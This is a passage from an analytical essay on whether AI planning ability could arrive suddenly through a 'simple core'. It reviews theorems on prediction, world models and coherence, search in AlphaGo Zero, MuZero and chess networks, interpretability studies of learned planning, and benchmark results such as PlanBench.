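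But the theorem requires a predictor to succeed on every sequence, including ones constructed to defeat it. A simple predictor can do well on many sequences far more complicated than itself. A short program that looks for repetition will learn any repeating pattern, even if the repeated part is a million random digits. Legg showed that one fixed, short predictor can learn any sequence whose first n digits take fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, at least from some point on. A sequence that requires a more complicated predictor must therefore keep exceeding this limit. If it did so at the 300th digit, reaching that digit would take about 10⁹⁰ steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. It is hard to see how anything in daily life could produce such a sequence without access to the predictor and far more computing power than seems physically possible.

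The objection is therefore weaker than it looks, but Legg's short predictor doesn't support the hypothesis either. After seeing 50 digits, it runs every program of up to 50 bits for 2⁵¹ steps each, or about 5 × 10³⁰ steps in total. It may also make any number of mistakes before its predictions become consistently correct. A useful core would have to learn the regularities of the actual world with limited experience and time. Legg thought a better theory would need to restrict both the sequences and the predictors in this way, and expected the mathematics to be much harder.

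A complicated predictor can still be fairly small. If the regularities that matter for planning had a complexity of ten million bits, Legg's theorem would require a predictor of about 1.25 megabytes, which is far larger than a five-line program but tiny compared with a network with billions of parameters.

### What a general agent has to know

Legg's theorem is about what predictors can be. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) examines what an agent must have learned if it can already reach many different goals. This is relevant to the claim that some ingredient is *necessary*, for which the Taylor–Soares exchange relied on intuition.

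They assume an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. Its rules don't change, there are at least two actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of steps to complete in order, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth n is the largest number of steps in any of them. For each goal, the agent's success rate must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible rate, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. They place no other conditions on the agent, so it could be a planner, a neural network without any visible planning, or a table of responses.

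Under these assumptions, an observer who only sees what the agent would do for each goal can work out how the environment behaves. If an action has probability P of leading to a certain state, the observer's estimate will be off by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If an event has a probability of 0.5 and an agent succeeds half as often as the best possible agent at goals of 51 steps, the estimate of that probability is within 0.14 of the truth. For goals of 5,001 steps, it is within 0.014. An agent that is mediocre at very long goals therefore has to contain an accurate world model.

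The method is to offer the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose a robot can press a lift button that works 70% of the time. The observer tells it to press the button ten times and lets it choose between making the lift come at most r times and making it come more than r times. At r = 6, "more than six" has a 65% chance, so the robot should aim for that. At r = 7, "more than seven" has only a 38% chance, so a good robot switches to "at most seven". The switching point shows that the button works about 70% of the time, even if the robot has no way to report this. More presses give a finer estimate. A less reliable robot might switch a little early or late, which is why the error depends on δ.

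Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered a fairly accurate model from them. The errors shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The theorem doesn't cover environments that the agent can only partly observe, although *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend it to them.

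Agents that care only about what happens immediately after their next action are an exception. They can be perfect without a world model, because they only need to know which action is best, not how likely any action is to work. Agents need a model when their goals have several steps.

The result strongly supports the claim that good long-range action must come with a great deal of knowledge about how the world works, as Hanson would expect. It does not support the necessity claim in the simple-core hypothesis. Richens and colleagues point out that they prove a world model exists in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan. A gigantic table with a good response for every goal would satisfy the theorem, and an observer could extract the model from it in the same way.

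The proof also gives some support to the idea that gains could be sudden. The observer can recover the whole model using only a small set of simple goals, and a complete model is in principle enough to plan for any goal in that environment. So an agent trained on a few kinds of task might already contain most of what it needs for many others. It might not be able to use this knowledge, but if it could, it would gain a lot very quickly.

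### Do coherent minds share one structure?

Richens and colleagues assume only that the agent is competent. Coherence theorems, which Yudkowsky relies on, start from the idea that a competent agent doesn't waste its resources. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* gives an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Suppose someone prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland. If she keeps taking a taxi to the city she prefers, and each ride costs $30, she pays $90 to end up where she started. Her strategy is "dominated", because staying at home would have left her in the same city with more money. The theorems are supposed to show that any agent that isn't maximising expected utility will follow a dominated strategy somewhere.

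Yudkowsky defended this idea in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay for Arbital. In his conversations with Ngo, he suggested that doubters take a few dozen choices that seem to break the rules of expected utility and work out how to extract money from whoever makes them. He said that an agent will lose money unless it gives each possible future a numerical weight, which decides how much to spend on preparing for it. The agent doesn't have to do this consciously or in words. If every capable mind has to weigh futures this way, all capable minds share something simple.

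Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that maximising expected utility rules out no behaviour. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* summarises his argument that, whatever an agent does, it could have a utility function that rates exactly that history above all others. The woman in the taxi may like going round in circles. A robot that just twitches could be perfectly coherent if its utility function ranks twitching highest. So we can't infer from a system's coherence that it pursues goals in any ordinary sense.

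Yudkowsky had allowed for some of this, agreeing that logic doesn't forbid someone from preferring one particular apple to another. The theorems apply only after one has said what the agent cares about. If it cares about which city it is in and how much money it has, the taxi rides are a waste. So the conclusion depends heavily on an assumption about what agents want, which the theorems don't supply.

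In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace replies to Shah by considering how a system might change. Real systems don't start with arbitrary utility functions. If a system already has some preferences about ordinary things like money, and keeps losing money because they conflict, then removing the conflicts should make it better at getting what it wants. It probably won't end up content just to twitch. This is a reasonable argument for a tendency, but the tendency's strength depends on how often the system meets situations that exploit its inconsistencies, and on whether it would be easier to fix each inconsistency separately.

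The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes this premise. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he quotes several writers who say that agents must either maximise expected utility or follow dominated strategies, and he denies that any theorem proves this. The gap appears when an agent's preferences leave some options unranked. Suppose someone can't rank a job in Paris against a job in Rome. A $1,000 bonus makes the Rome job better, but she still can't rank it against Paris. No single scale can represent these preferences, because if Paris and Rome had the same score, Rome with the bonus would have to score higher than Paris.

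She might lose the bonus by giving up Rome with the bonus for Paris, and then Paris for Rome without it. She can avoid this with a simple rule: never accept an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. She then follows no dominated strategy in this case, although she has no utility function.

One defender of Yudkowsky's essay replied to such critics that they had the wrong theorem in mind. The best-known result, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, assumes that an agent can rank every pair of options, but Yudkowsky never mentions it in the essay and argues from avoidable losses instead. That correction is fair, but the woman with two job offers has no avoidable losses. A better reply is that her choices on any one occasion look just like those of someone with a utility function. If she takes Paris and keeps it, an observer could say that she liked Paris best. This reply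 defends the theorem only in a form that is open to Shah's objection, because the observer picks the utility function after seeing her choices.

Even if the theorems proved everything their supporters want, they would constrain an agent's choices but not its internal workings. A ball rolling downhill never goes in a circle, and one can describe it as always preferring lower ground, but it doesn't plan. Richens and colleagues note that one may be able to assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random. A planner and a large collection of well-adjusted habits could both avoid every wasteful trade. Coherence is therefore a reason to expect capable minds to behave alike in some respects, but a much weaker reason to expect them to use the same short procedure.

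### Short, cheap and small

A short program can take a long time to run. To find out whether a 100-digit number is prime, a program can try dividing it by every smaller number. This program is only a few lines long, but it would need about 10⁵⁰ divisions even if it stopped at the square root. The mathematician Michael Rabin found another test that also takes only a few lines but finishes almost at once, with a probability of error that can be made as small as one likes.

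AIXI and the halfway-point procedure are like the first program. A core that made AI systems much better at planning on existing computers would have to be like Rabin's test, at least for real-world problems. Nothing above rules out such a core. But people found Rabin's test by understanding a particular regularity in numbers, and nobody has identified a similar regularity in planning in general.

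A trained network can have low Kolmogorov complexity without being small. Its complexity is at most about the length of the training program plus the training data. If a network learned everything by practising in a simulation with short rules, it would count as simple by this measure, even if it had billions of parameters and nobody could find anything compact inside. Soares's claim that good consequentialist reasoning is low-K could be true for that reason alone. It would then be little evidence about whether a system could gain the core in one step, because the short program might have to run for months and build up the ability bit by bit.

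Whether AI progress is lumpy depends more on how many extra parameters and how much extra training a network needs to plan once it already knows a good deal about the world. If it needs little of either, it could learn to plan quickly. None of these theorems quantifies this, so researchers have to measure it in systems where they can distinguish the planner from the knowledge it uses.

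## How much does an identifiable planner add?

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, built such a system, the General Problem Solver (GPS), with their colleague J. C. Shaw in the late 1950s. GPS kept its method for solving problems separate from its information about any particular problem (Newell and Simon, 1958, *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*). Newell and Simon hoped the same method would work on many kinds of task.

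### One method and many tables

GPS used means-ends analysis. It compared the present situation with the goal, picked out a difference between them, and looked in a table for an action that reduces differences of that kind. If it couldn't take that action yet, it made whatever was missing into a new goal and started again. For a traveller who wants to be in Oxford, the difference is distance. The table lists flying as a way to reduce distance, but flying requires being at the airport. Getting to the airport becomes the next goal, and the table lists a taxi for that.

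In one run, GPS had to turn the logical formula R·(−P ⊃ Q), "R, and if not P then Q", into (Q ∨ P)·R, "Q or P, and R", using only a fixed list of rewriting rules. R was on the wrong side, so GPS swapped the two halves. The left half then had an "if" where the goal had an "or", so GPS applied a rule that turns "if not P then Q" into "P or Q". That left P and Q in the wrong order, and GPS swapped them to finish the proof.

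GPS also worked on puzzles such as missionaries and cannibals. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The puzzle is awkward for means-ends analysis because at one point two people have to row back, which looks like a step away from the goal.

GPS never got far beyond small, exactly defined problems like these. For each new task, people had to list the objects, the actions, the conditions for each action, the differences that mattered and the order to tackle them in. The table for logic didn't help with the river puzzle. When the table didn't single out a good action, GPS had to try alternatives, and the number of alternatives grew as quickly as it did for the route planner.

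This history suggests an objection to the idea of a simple core. Early researchers in symbolic AI, who wrote out knowledge and reasoning as explicit rules, looked directly for general methods of thought. If a short general method worked well, they should have found it.

Ruthenis accepts this argument against a core that works on its own. He would have expected people to work out universal reasoning in the last century if it were simple and didn't need a large amount of intricately organised data. He concludes that the core is useful only on top of a complicated world model and a set of heuristics. The commenter who had brought up AIXI replied that symbolic AI did succeed, in proof assistants, computer algebra and planning software, and that people stopped calling these AI once they worked. The commenter also asked why anyone should think a piece is missing, since if the core needs so much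 content, AI researchers may already have the core and need only the content.

Ruthenis's defence is reasonable, since EMYCIN was useless without its rules too. Researchers can also test it, because it implies that search should add almost nothing to a system that knows very little and a lot to one that knows a great deal.

### Search in AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 successor to the Go program that Taylor discussed, suits this test because its search is a separate procedure that can be switched off. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it works. A neural network looks at a board position and outputs a probability for each move, along with an estimate of how likely the current player is to win. The search then repeats three steps:

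1. Starting from the current position, follow the most promising move, then the most promising reply, and so on, until reaching a position that the search has not yet examined.
2. Run the network once on that new position.
3. Go back along the path, add one to the visit count of each move on it, and update each move's average value.

"Most promising" means the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions the search has found beyond a move. U is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the probability the network gave the move and N is the number of times the search has visited it. Suppose U equals P / (1 + N). Move A has P = 0.6, five visits and an average value of 0.50, so it scores 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60. Move B has P = 0.3, one visit and a value of 0.48, so it scores 0.48 + 0.15 = 0.63, and the search tries B next. If the new position beyond B is worth only 0.30, B's score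 falls to 0.39 + 0.10 = 0.49, and the search returns to A. When time runs out, the program favours the move with the most visits.

In a tournament with five seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185. Its network alone, which played the move with the highest probability without searching, had a rating of 3,055. A 200-point gap means the stronger player wins about 75% of the time. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap here means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full system. *Learning to Play* (2026) accordingly says that the search matters a great deal.

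This comparison shows how much search during play adds to a trained network, not how good AlphaGo Zero would have been if it had never used search. During training, the program ran 1,600 rounds of search for each move, and the network learned to predict the moves the search selected. The network had therefore already learned much of what earlier searches had found. Without search during play, it was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, the 2015 version that used search to beat the European champion and had a rating of 3,144.

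Better networks also helped a great deal. Silver and colleagues tried different networks with AlphaGo Zero's search. A newer design added more than 600 points, and combining the earlier programs' two networks into one added about 600 more. These gains came from better judgement of positions, since the search was the same throughout.

AlphaGo Zero had its whole search procedure from the first minute of training, but it played at random because its network was random. After three hours it was capturing stones like a human beginner, and after 19 hours it had learned the fundamentals of Go strategy. After 36 hours it surpassed the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Its rating rose smoothly throughout, which agrees with Ruthenis's prediction. Like the chess programs of the 1980s, it was a complete planner that improved gradually. The rise took three days, however, so anyone who saw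 only the finished program would have seen a large jump.

The search itself was compact and reusable. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that used the same algorithm for chess and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second and beat the chess engine Stockfish, which examined 70 million. Within board games, then, it had nearly the kind of simple core that the hypothesis describes, but it had to train a new network for each game, and what it learned about one game didn't carry over to the other.

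### Where the search matters

MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, also learns its own world model. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) removed MuZero's search from different stages to find out where it helped. They tested it on eight tasks, including video games, simulated robots, Go on a small board and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. They scored performance on a scale where 0% is an untrained network and 100% is the full system.

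| Where MuZero uses its full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere; it looks only one step ahead, and only to learn | 46.7% |
| To work out what the network should learn | 68.5% |
| To choose moves during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and also to choose moves after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit came during training. Search gave the network better moves to imitate and took the system into more useful situations to learn from. Search after training added only about ten points, except in Go and Acrobot (a task in which a two-part pendulum has to be swung upright), where it helped a lot. The Go result fits the large gap that Silver and colleagues found.

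Even when Hamrick and colleagues limited the search to two steps ahead during training, the resulting networks were reasonably good at Sokoban and Go. They suspected that many popular test environments don't require much sophisticated reasoning, so these results may understate the value of planning on harder problems.

Another of their experiments resembles running the five-line route planner with a perfect map and an unreliable score. They gave trained agents an exact simulator of the game and replaced the guided search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before it goes deeper. Performance collapsed. In Sokoban, trying each of the five possible actions once and choosing the one with the best predicted value worked much worse than taking the network's top-ranked action. The agents had seldom taken the actions the network ranked low, so its estimates of their value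 were often wrong, and the search chose some of them because of those errors. The standard search mostly avoids this problem because the network steers it towards familiar moves.

They also trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simplified Pac-Man game and tested them on mazes of a new kind. Search with the exact simulator helped, especially for agents that had seen few mazes. But the agents' scores levelled off well below those of agents trained directly on the new mazes, and fell when they searched too much. This suggests that a planner by itself isn't enough to carry ability into new situations. The agents knew only one game, though, so the experiment doesn't show how well a planner would do with broad knowledge.

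### Buying skill in advance

In chess, a network can do without most of the search during play. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) had Stockfish score every legal move in positions from ten million human games. This gave them about 15 billion scores, equivalent to 24 years of running Stockfish continuously. They trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict the scores and had it play the move it rated highest. It reached a rating of 2,895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs there. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) does not call such networks "grandmaster" because their ratings depend so much on the opponents.

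Memorisation cannot explain this strength, because almost every game soon reaches positions that no one has played before. The network also solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles that required finding the whole winning sequence, while AlphaZero with search solved 95.6%. So learned heuristics can do a great deal that seems to require planning.

Ruoss and colleagues also had programs play one another with and without search. The versions without search used only a value network, which scores the position after each legal move.

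| Program | Value network only | With 400 rounds of search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 | 478 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 | 440 |

The gains from search in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's methods, are much smaller than AlphaGo Zero's 2,130 points, but the scales differ. Strong chess players often draw, which compresses their ratings. The Go comparison also used a longer search, and its baseline was a network that proposed moves without scoring the positions they led to. The difference in points therefore doesn't show that search is four or five times as important in Go as in chess.

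The searchless network still fell about 400 points short of the version of Stockfish that had taught it, and Ruoss and colleagues didn't know whether a larger network would close the gap. In winning positions, several moves could all look like near-certain wins, so the network could start one winning plan, switch to another on the next turn, and occasionally end up with a draw. The researchers dealt with this by letting Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when all of them looked almost certain to win. A short search seems to help most with keeping to one plan, which Soares emphasised in his laser comparison.

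This experiment tests whether a network can learn the results of a search that another program has already done. It can't show that this level is reachable without search, because the network learned from years of searching by Stockfish. The strongest searchless chess network described in *Beyond Search-Imitation* also learned by imitating a search. The best engines still search during play. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela in April 2026.

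In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how far training can replace search. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method to play Hex, in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. He found that using ten times as much computing power for training could make up for using about one-fifteenth as much for search during play. For example, with ten times the training, a program that examines ten positions per move could match one that examines 150.

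In the range where performance was improving steadily, ten times as much training computation added about 500 Elo points. A fifteenfold increase in search therefore added about the same, regardless of how much training the network had. Elo points measure the odds of winning on a logarithmic scale, so adding points multiplies the odds. In this sense search does multiply the value of what a network has learned, but a developer can increase search gradually, one position at a time.

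Jones looked for sudden improvements, or "spikes", which might have meant that a network had discovered a key insight. He found none as he increased either the computation or the size of the board. But below a certain amount of training, the networks played no better than chance, and this minimum grew about fourfold with each increase in board size. Jones cautioned that the smoothness might be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules. All his networks also used search from the start, so he measured how a planner improves with more resources, not what happens when a system first acquires one.

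### Plans that nobody programmed

DeepMind's engineers wrote the search code in AlphaGo Zero and MuZero. The simple-core hypothesis is mostly about planning that arises inside a network through training, which is harder to find because it has no separate code.

Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind reported signs of planning in a network with no built-in planner in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). They trained a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, to play Sokoban. It could update its internal state several times before each move, but it had no simulator or search procedure. After training, it solved more levels if the researchers made it wait a few turns before moving. Extra time helps a planner but shouldn't help a system that only matches positions to moves, so this suggested that the network was using the time to plan.

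Thomas Bush and colleagues found more direct evidence in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would later step onto the square and the direction in which it would push a box off it. The predictions were accurate enough to map the network's intended routes before it moved. As the network kept computing, it extended routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and replaced routes that wouldn't work.

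A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the network's activity to represent a different route. The agent often took that route, which is good evidence that the representation guides its moves. Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues, who studied networks of the same kind, later traced much of the mechanism. Certain groups of units each represent movement in one direction, and learned connections extend a path one square at a time and stop it at obstacles. This is a real and fairly compact planning procedure, but its parts represent directions on a grid.

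Leela's network shows a different kind of look-ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues switched off Leela's programmed search and studied how the network chose its first move in difficult puzzles. They replaced the network's activity at one square with activity from a slightly different position, then measured how much worse its choice became. Squares where later moves of the winning sequence would land were unusually important. Some parts of the network carried information from those squares back to the square of the first move. A probe could also predict the best move two turns later.

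These puzzles mostly have one forced winning line, and the evidence covers only a few moves of it. Jenner and colleagues did not show that the network compares many lines, as a tree search does. Their result still complicates comparisons between programs with and without search, because if a network looks ahead internally, switching off the programmed search removes only part of the planning. Some of the 3,055 points of AlphaGo Zero's network may come from internal planning, and Ruoss and colleagues' chess network may also plan internally, though nobody has shown this for either network. The comparisons measure the gain from additional search, which may be smaller than the total contribution of planning.

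Language models are the best place to look for something more general, because a single network learns from text on many subjects. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, writes rhyming couplets. They replaced parts of the model with a more readable substitute built from "features", which tend to correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how those features affected the output. In one couplet the first line ended with "grab it", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model had written any of the second line.

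When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", though it didn't rhyme. The model had therefore chosen the last word first and was picking the earlier words to suit it, a small case of backward chaining. But the researchers saw only a couple of candidate words at a time, and nothing like a long search through possible lines.

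In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen examined how this ability changes with model size. They count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a later word both leads the model to write that word and affects the words before it. For example, a model that is about to write "accountant" has to write "an" first, not "a". Larger models in the Qwen3 family did this more reliably, while some smaller ones had a weaker mechanism that sometimes failed. When writing couplets, models often settled on a rhyme in advance, but even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead.

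Partial mechanisms of this kind are evidence against the view that a network either has a planner or lacks one, at least for planning a few words ahead. They provide little evidence about plans that take weeks. Current models also do much of their planning in writing, where they can list options, check them and start again. Studies of a single line of verse don't cover that kind of planning.

Described broadly enough, all these networks represent something in the future and let it affect what they do now. Yudkowsky could reasonably call that a shared pattern. But the mechanisms researchers have found are specific to each network's task. The Sokoban network extends paths across squares, Leela passes information along a line of chess moves, and Claude uses features for particular words. Nobody could move one of these mechanisms into another network and expect it to work. Among the systems discussed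 here, the procedures that people have reused across tasks, such as means-ends analysis and AlphaZero's tree search, were written by people.

The game-playing networks are weak evidence against a general core, because a network trained only on Sokoban doesn't need one. Language models could provide stronger evidence. Researchers could find the parts that a model uses to plan a rhyme, disable them, and see whether the model also gets worse at planning a proof or a computer program. If it did, and its knowledge of mathematics and programming was intact, that would be the first good evidence that a single planner is used in several fields.

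## Have planning abilities arrived suddenly?

If language models had acquired a planner that works in several fields, their scores on many kinds of planning problem should have risen together within a short time. Some of their test scores have risen suddenly, but since 2022 researchers have argued about how many of these jumps reflect a change in the models and how many come from the scoring method.

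### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller ones. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, while those with 13 billion or more did much better.

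One of their examples, chain-of-thought prompting, bears directly on planning. It encourages a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. On maths problems, this beat answering at once only in models with about 100 billion parameters or more. Anyone could use this simple trick, but it didn't help until the model was good enough at each step.

Another example shows how easy it is to suspect a missing part where there isn't one. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers thought the architecture might be the cause and suggested trying a different one. Google's PaLM, a larger model without the suggested changes, later did better than guessing.

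*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of these jumps came from the scoring. As in the 200-step example, a test that gives no credit for a partly right answer can make steady improvement look like a breakthrough. When the researchers gave GPT-3 models four-digit additions and measured how far each answer was from the right one, the sudden improvement became smooth. Using more test questions, they found that even the smallest models got some answers exactly right. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-bench appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

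Wei and colleagues had already warned that such scoring could hide gradual gains. They thought this didn't fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a model to get a long answer exactly right. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored some of those tests with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the correct answers, and the jumps disappeared again.

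*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that the Brier score can improve without any gain in ability. Suppose each question has four options and the right answers are spread evenly among them. A model that always puts all its confidence in option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that gives every option 25% has a better score of 0.75, but neither has learned anything about the questions. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also disputes that changing the scoring removes the jumps, pointing to breaks that remain in tasks such as modular arithmetic. The choice of score explains many of the jumps, but probably not all.

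### Lucky runs and missing pieces

Most studies of emergence train only one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models, with those of the same size differing only in their random starting points. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly failed, with few in between. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one, so the division was not caused by the scoring method.

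The chance of success rose gradually with model size. Suppose four successive sizes of model have a 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% chance of learning some skill. A company that trains one model of each size might well see two failures followed by two successes, and conclude that the skill appears at the third size. In the experiment, successful models first appeared suddenly at a certain minimum size, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

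In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what changes inside a model when an ability appears. They used the Pythia language models, which have ten training runs at each of several sizes and many saved copies from each run. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Models usually went from almost never giving the right number to giving it a fairly high probability within the 1,000 steps between two saved copies, in a training run of 143,000 steps. The timing of this jump varied a great deal between runs of the same size, though it tended to come earlier in larger models.

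The change coincided with new attention patterns, which determine which earlier words or numbers a model uses for its next prediction. The researchers copied these patterns from the version saved just after the jump into the version saved just before it. The earlier version then had most of the ability, although nothing else in it had changed.

That is a real case of Christiano's missing gear, but the models had at most 410 million parameters and the abilities were tiny, such as repeating a sequence or working out which of two people a sentence refers to. Even for these abilities, the missing part was several patterns that had to work together. As with the quanta of Michaud and colleagues, many small jumps like these could still add up to gradual progress in planning.

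### PlanBench before and after o1

If language models were missing a large part, the best candidate is whatever turned them into reasoning models. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, and can write more when a problem is harder. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. People had already been prompting models to write chains of thought for years, but OpenAI gave these models extra training to write them well.

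A group at Arizona State University had been testing language models' planning since 2022 with a set of tests called *PlanBench* (2022). It includes 600 Blocksworld problems, in which a model has to rearrange three to five blocks by moving one at a time. Each problem's shortest solution takes between 2 and 16 steps. Another version, Mystery Blocksworld, has the same problems but changes the words, so that a model can't rely on what it knows about blocks. A general search procedure would do equally well on both, because the words don't affect which moves are possible.

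Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, compared o1-preview with the models before it.

| Test | Best earlier language model | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4.3% | 52.8% |
| Disguised with random strings | 0% | 37.3% |

This is the sort of change a new general procedure would produce, since the gain relative to the starting point was largest on the disguised problems, where knowledge of blocks was no help. The results for the smaller o1-mini are even more suggestive. It solved 56.6% of the ordinary problems, fewer than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but 19.1% of the disguised ones, on which Llama scored 3.5% at best.

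The procedure was far from complete, though. On 110 larger problems that needed 20 to 40 steps, o1-preview's score fell to 23.6%. If 10 steps is typical of the small problems and 30 of the large ones, a constant error rate per step would have given it about 94%. So the model made more mistakes per step on the larger problems. Valmeekam and colleagues also changed 100 of the small problems so that they had no solution. The model correctly identified only 27 of these as impossible, and it produced a full plan for 54.

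*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in Logistics, a package-delivery task. The model solved 94% of the ordinary problems and 52% of the disguised ones. OpenAI hadn't explained how o1 worked, but the researchers guessed that it resembled AlphaGo, with pieces of reasoning in place of moves. If they are right, o1 combined a search procedure with a model that already contained a lot of knowledge, which is where Ruthenis would expect a core to help most.

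Christiano would expect a slightly worse version to have come before o1-preview, and one did. Researchers had already connected ordinary language models to a separate program that checked each plan and sent back the mistakes. Valmeekam and colleagues report that this arrangement had solved 82% of a sample of the Blocksworld problems. It needed an exact checker, which most real projects lack, so o1-preview was a bigger step for problems that no program can check than for Blocksworld.

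### From zero to the level of specialist planners

PlanBench's small problems are now easy for the best models. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 much harder ones, spread evenly over eight kinds of task. Some had as many as 477 blocks or required plans of more than 1,000 steps. The models had one attempt at each and couldn't use other software. The researchers also made a disguised version of each problem by replacing every name with a random string.

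| System | Ordinary problems solved | Disguised problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best specialist planner | 234 | 234 |

The main divide in the table is between models with reasoning training and models without it. Among reasoning models, the scores rise in moderate steps. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and GPT-5 that August, but the difference between their scores isn't evidence that planning arrived within those four months, because GPT-4.1 wasn't a reasoning model and DeepSeek-R1, which was, had come out before it.

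Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems when they were disguised. It sometimes recognised a familiar puzzle from its structure, such as Sokoban from a grid with things to push, but only in four of the eight kinds of task. It solved seven fewer problems in those four and seven fewer in the other four. If recognition explained its success, it should have lost far more in the four it didn't recognise.

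So the best models have much of the independence from subject matter that the simple-core hypothesis predicts, but they may not use a single procedure. In Blocksworld, Gemini often avoided searching by first taking every stack apart, as one can in Bylander's block puzzle. Its reasoning mixed special methods like this with more general ones. Its results were also uneven. It solved all 45 problems about collecting spanners, while the specialist planners solved between 15 and 38. But it solved only 16 of the 45 problems about planetary rovers, while the specialist planners solved between 28 and 34.

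Other recent studies disagree about what disguising a problem reveals. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) takes the drop in scores to confirm that models rely on knowledge of the world rather than on search. That is a reasonable explanation for GPT-5, which lost a quarter of its successes, but a weak one for Gemini, which lost 6%. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) restated Blocksworld as an abstract problem about graphs. It reports that Gemini 3 often found the shortest possible plan, while specialist planners stopped doing so as the problems grew. Beyond a certain size, the model failed intermittently, whereas the planners failed completely once they ran out of resources.

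Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed the terms in Blocksworld a few at a time. The model they tested produced valid plans 67.5% of the time with no terms renamed and 40.0% of the time with all of them renamed. A model can apparently rely partly on familiar words and partly on the structure of the problem, so the ability to carry planning over to new subjects seems to be a matter of degree.

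### How large was the jump?

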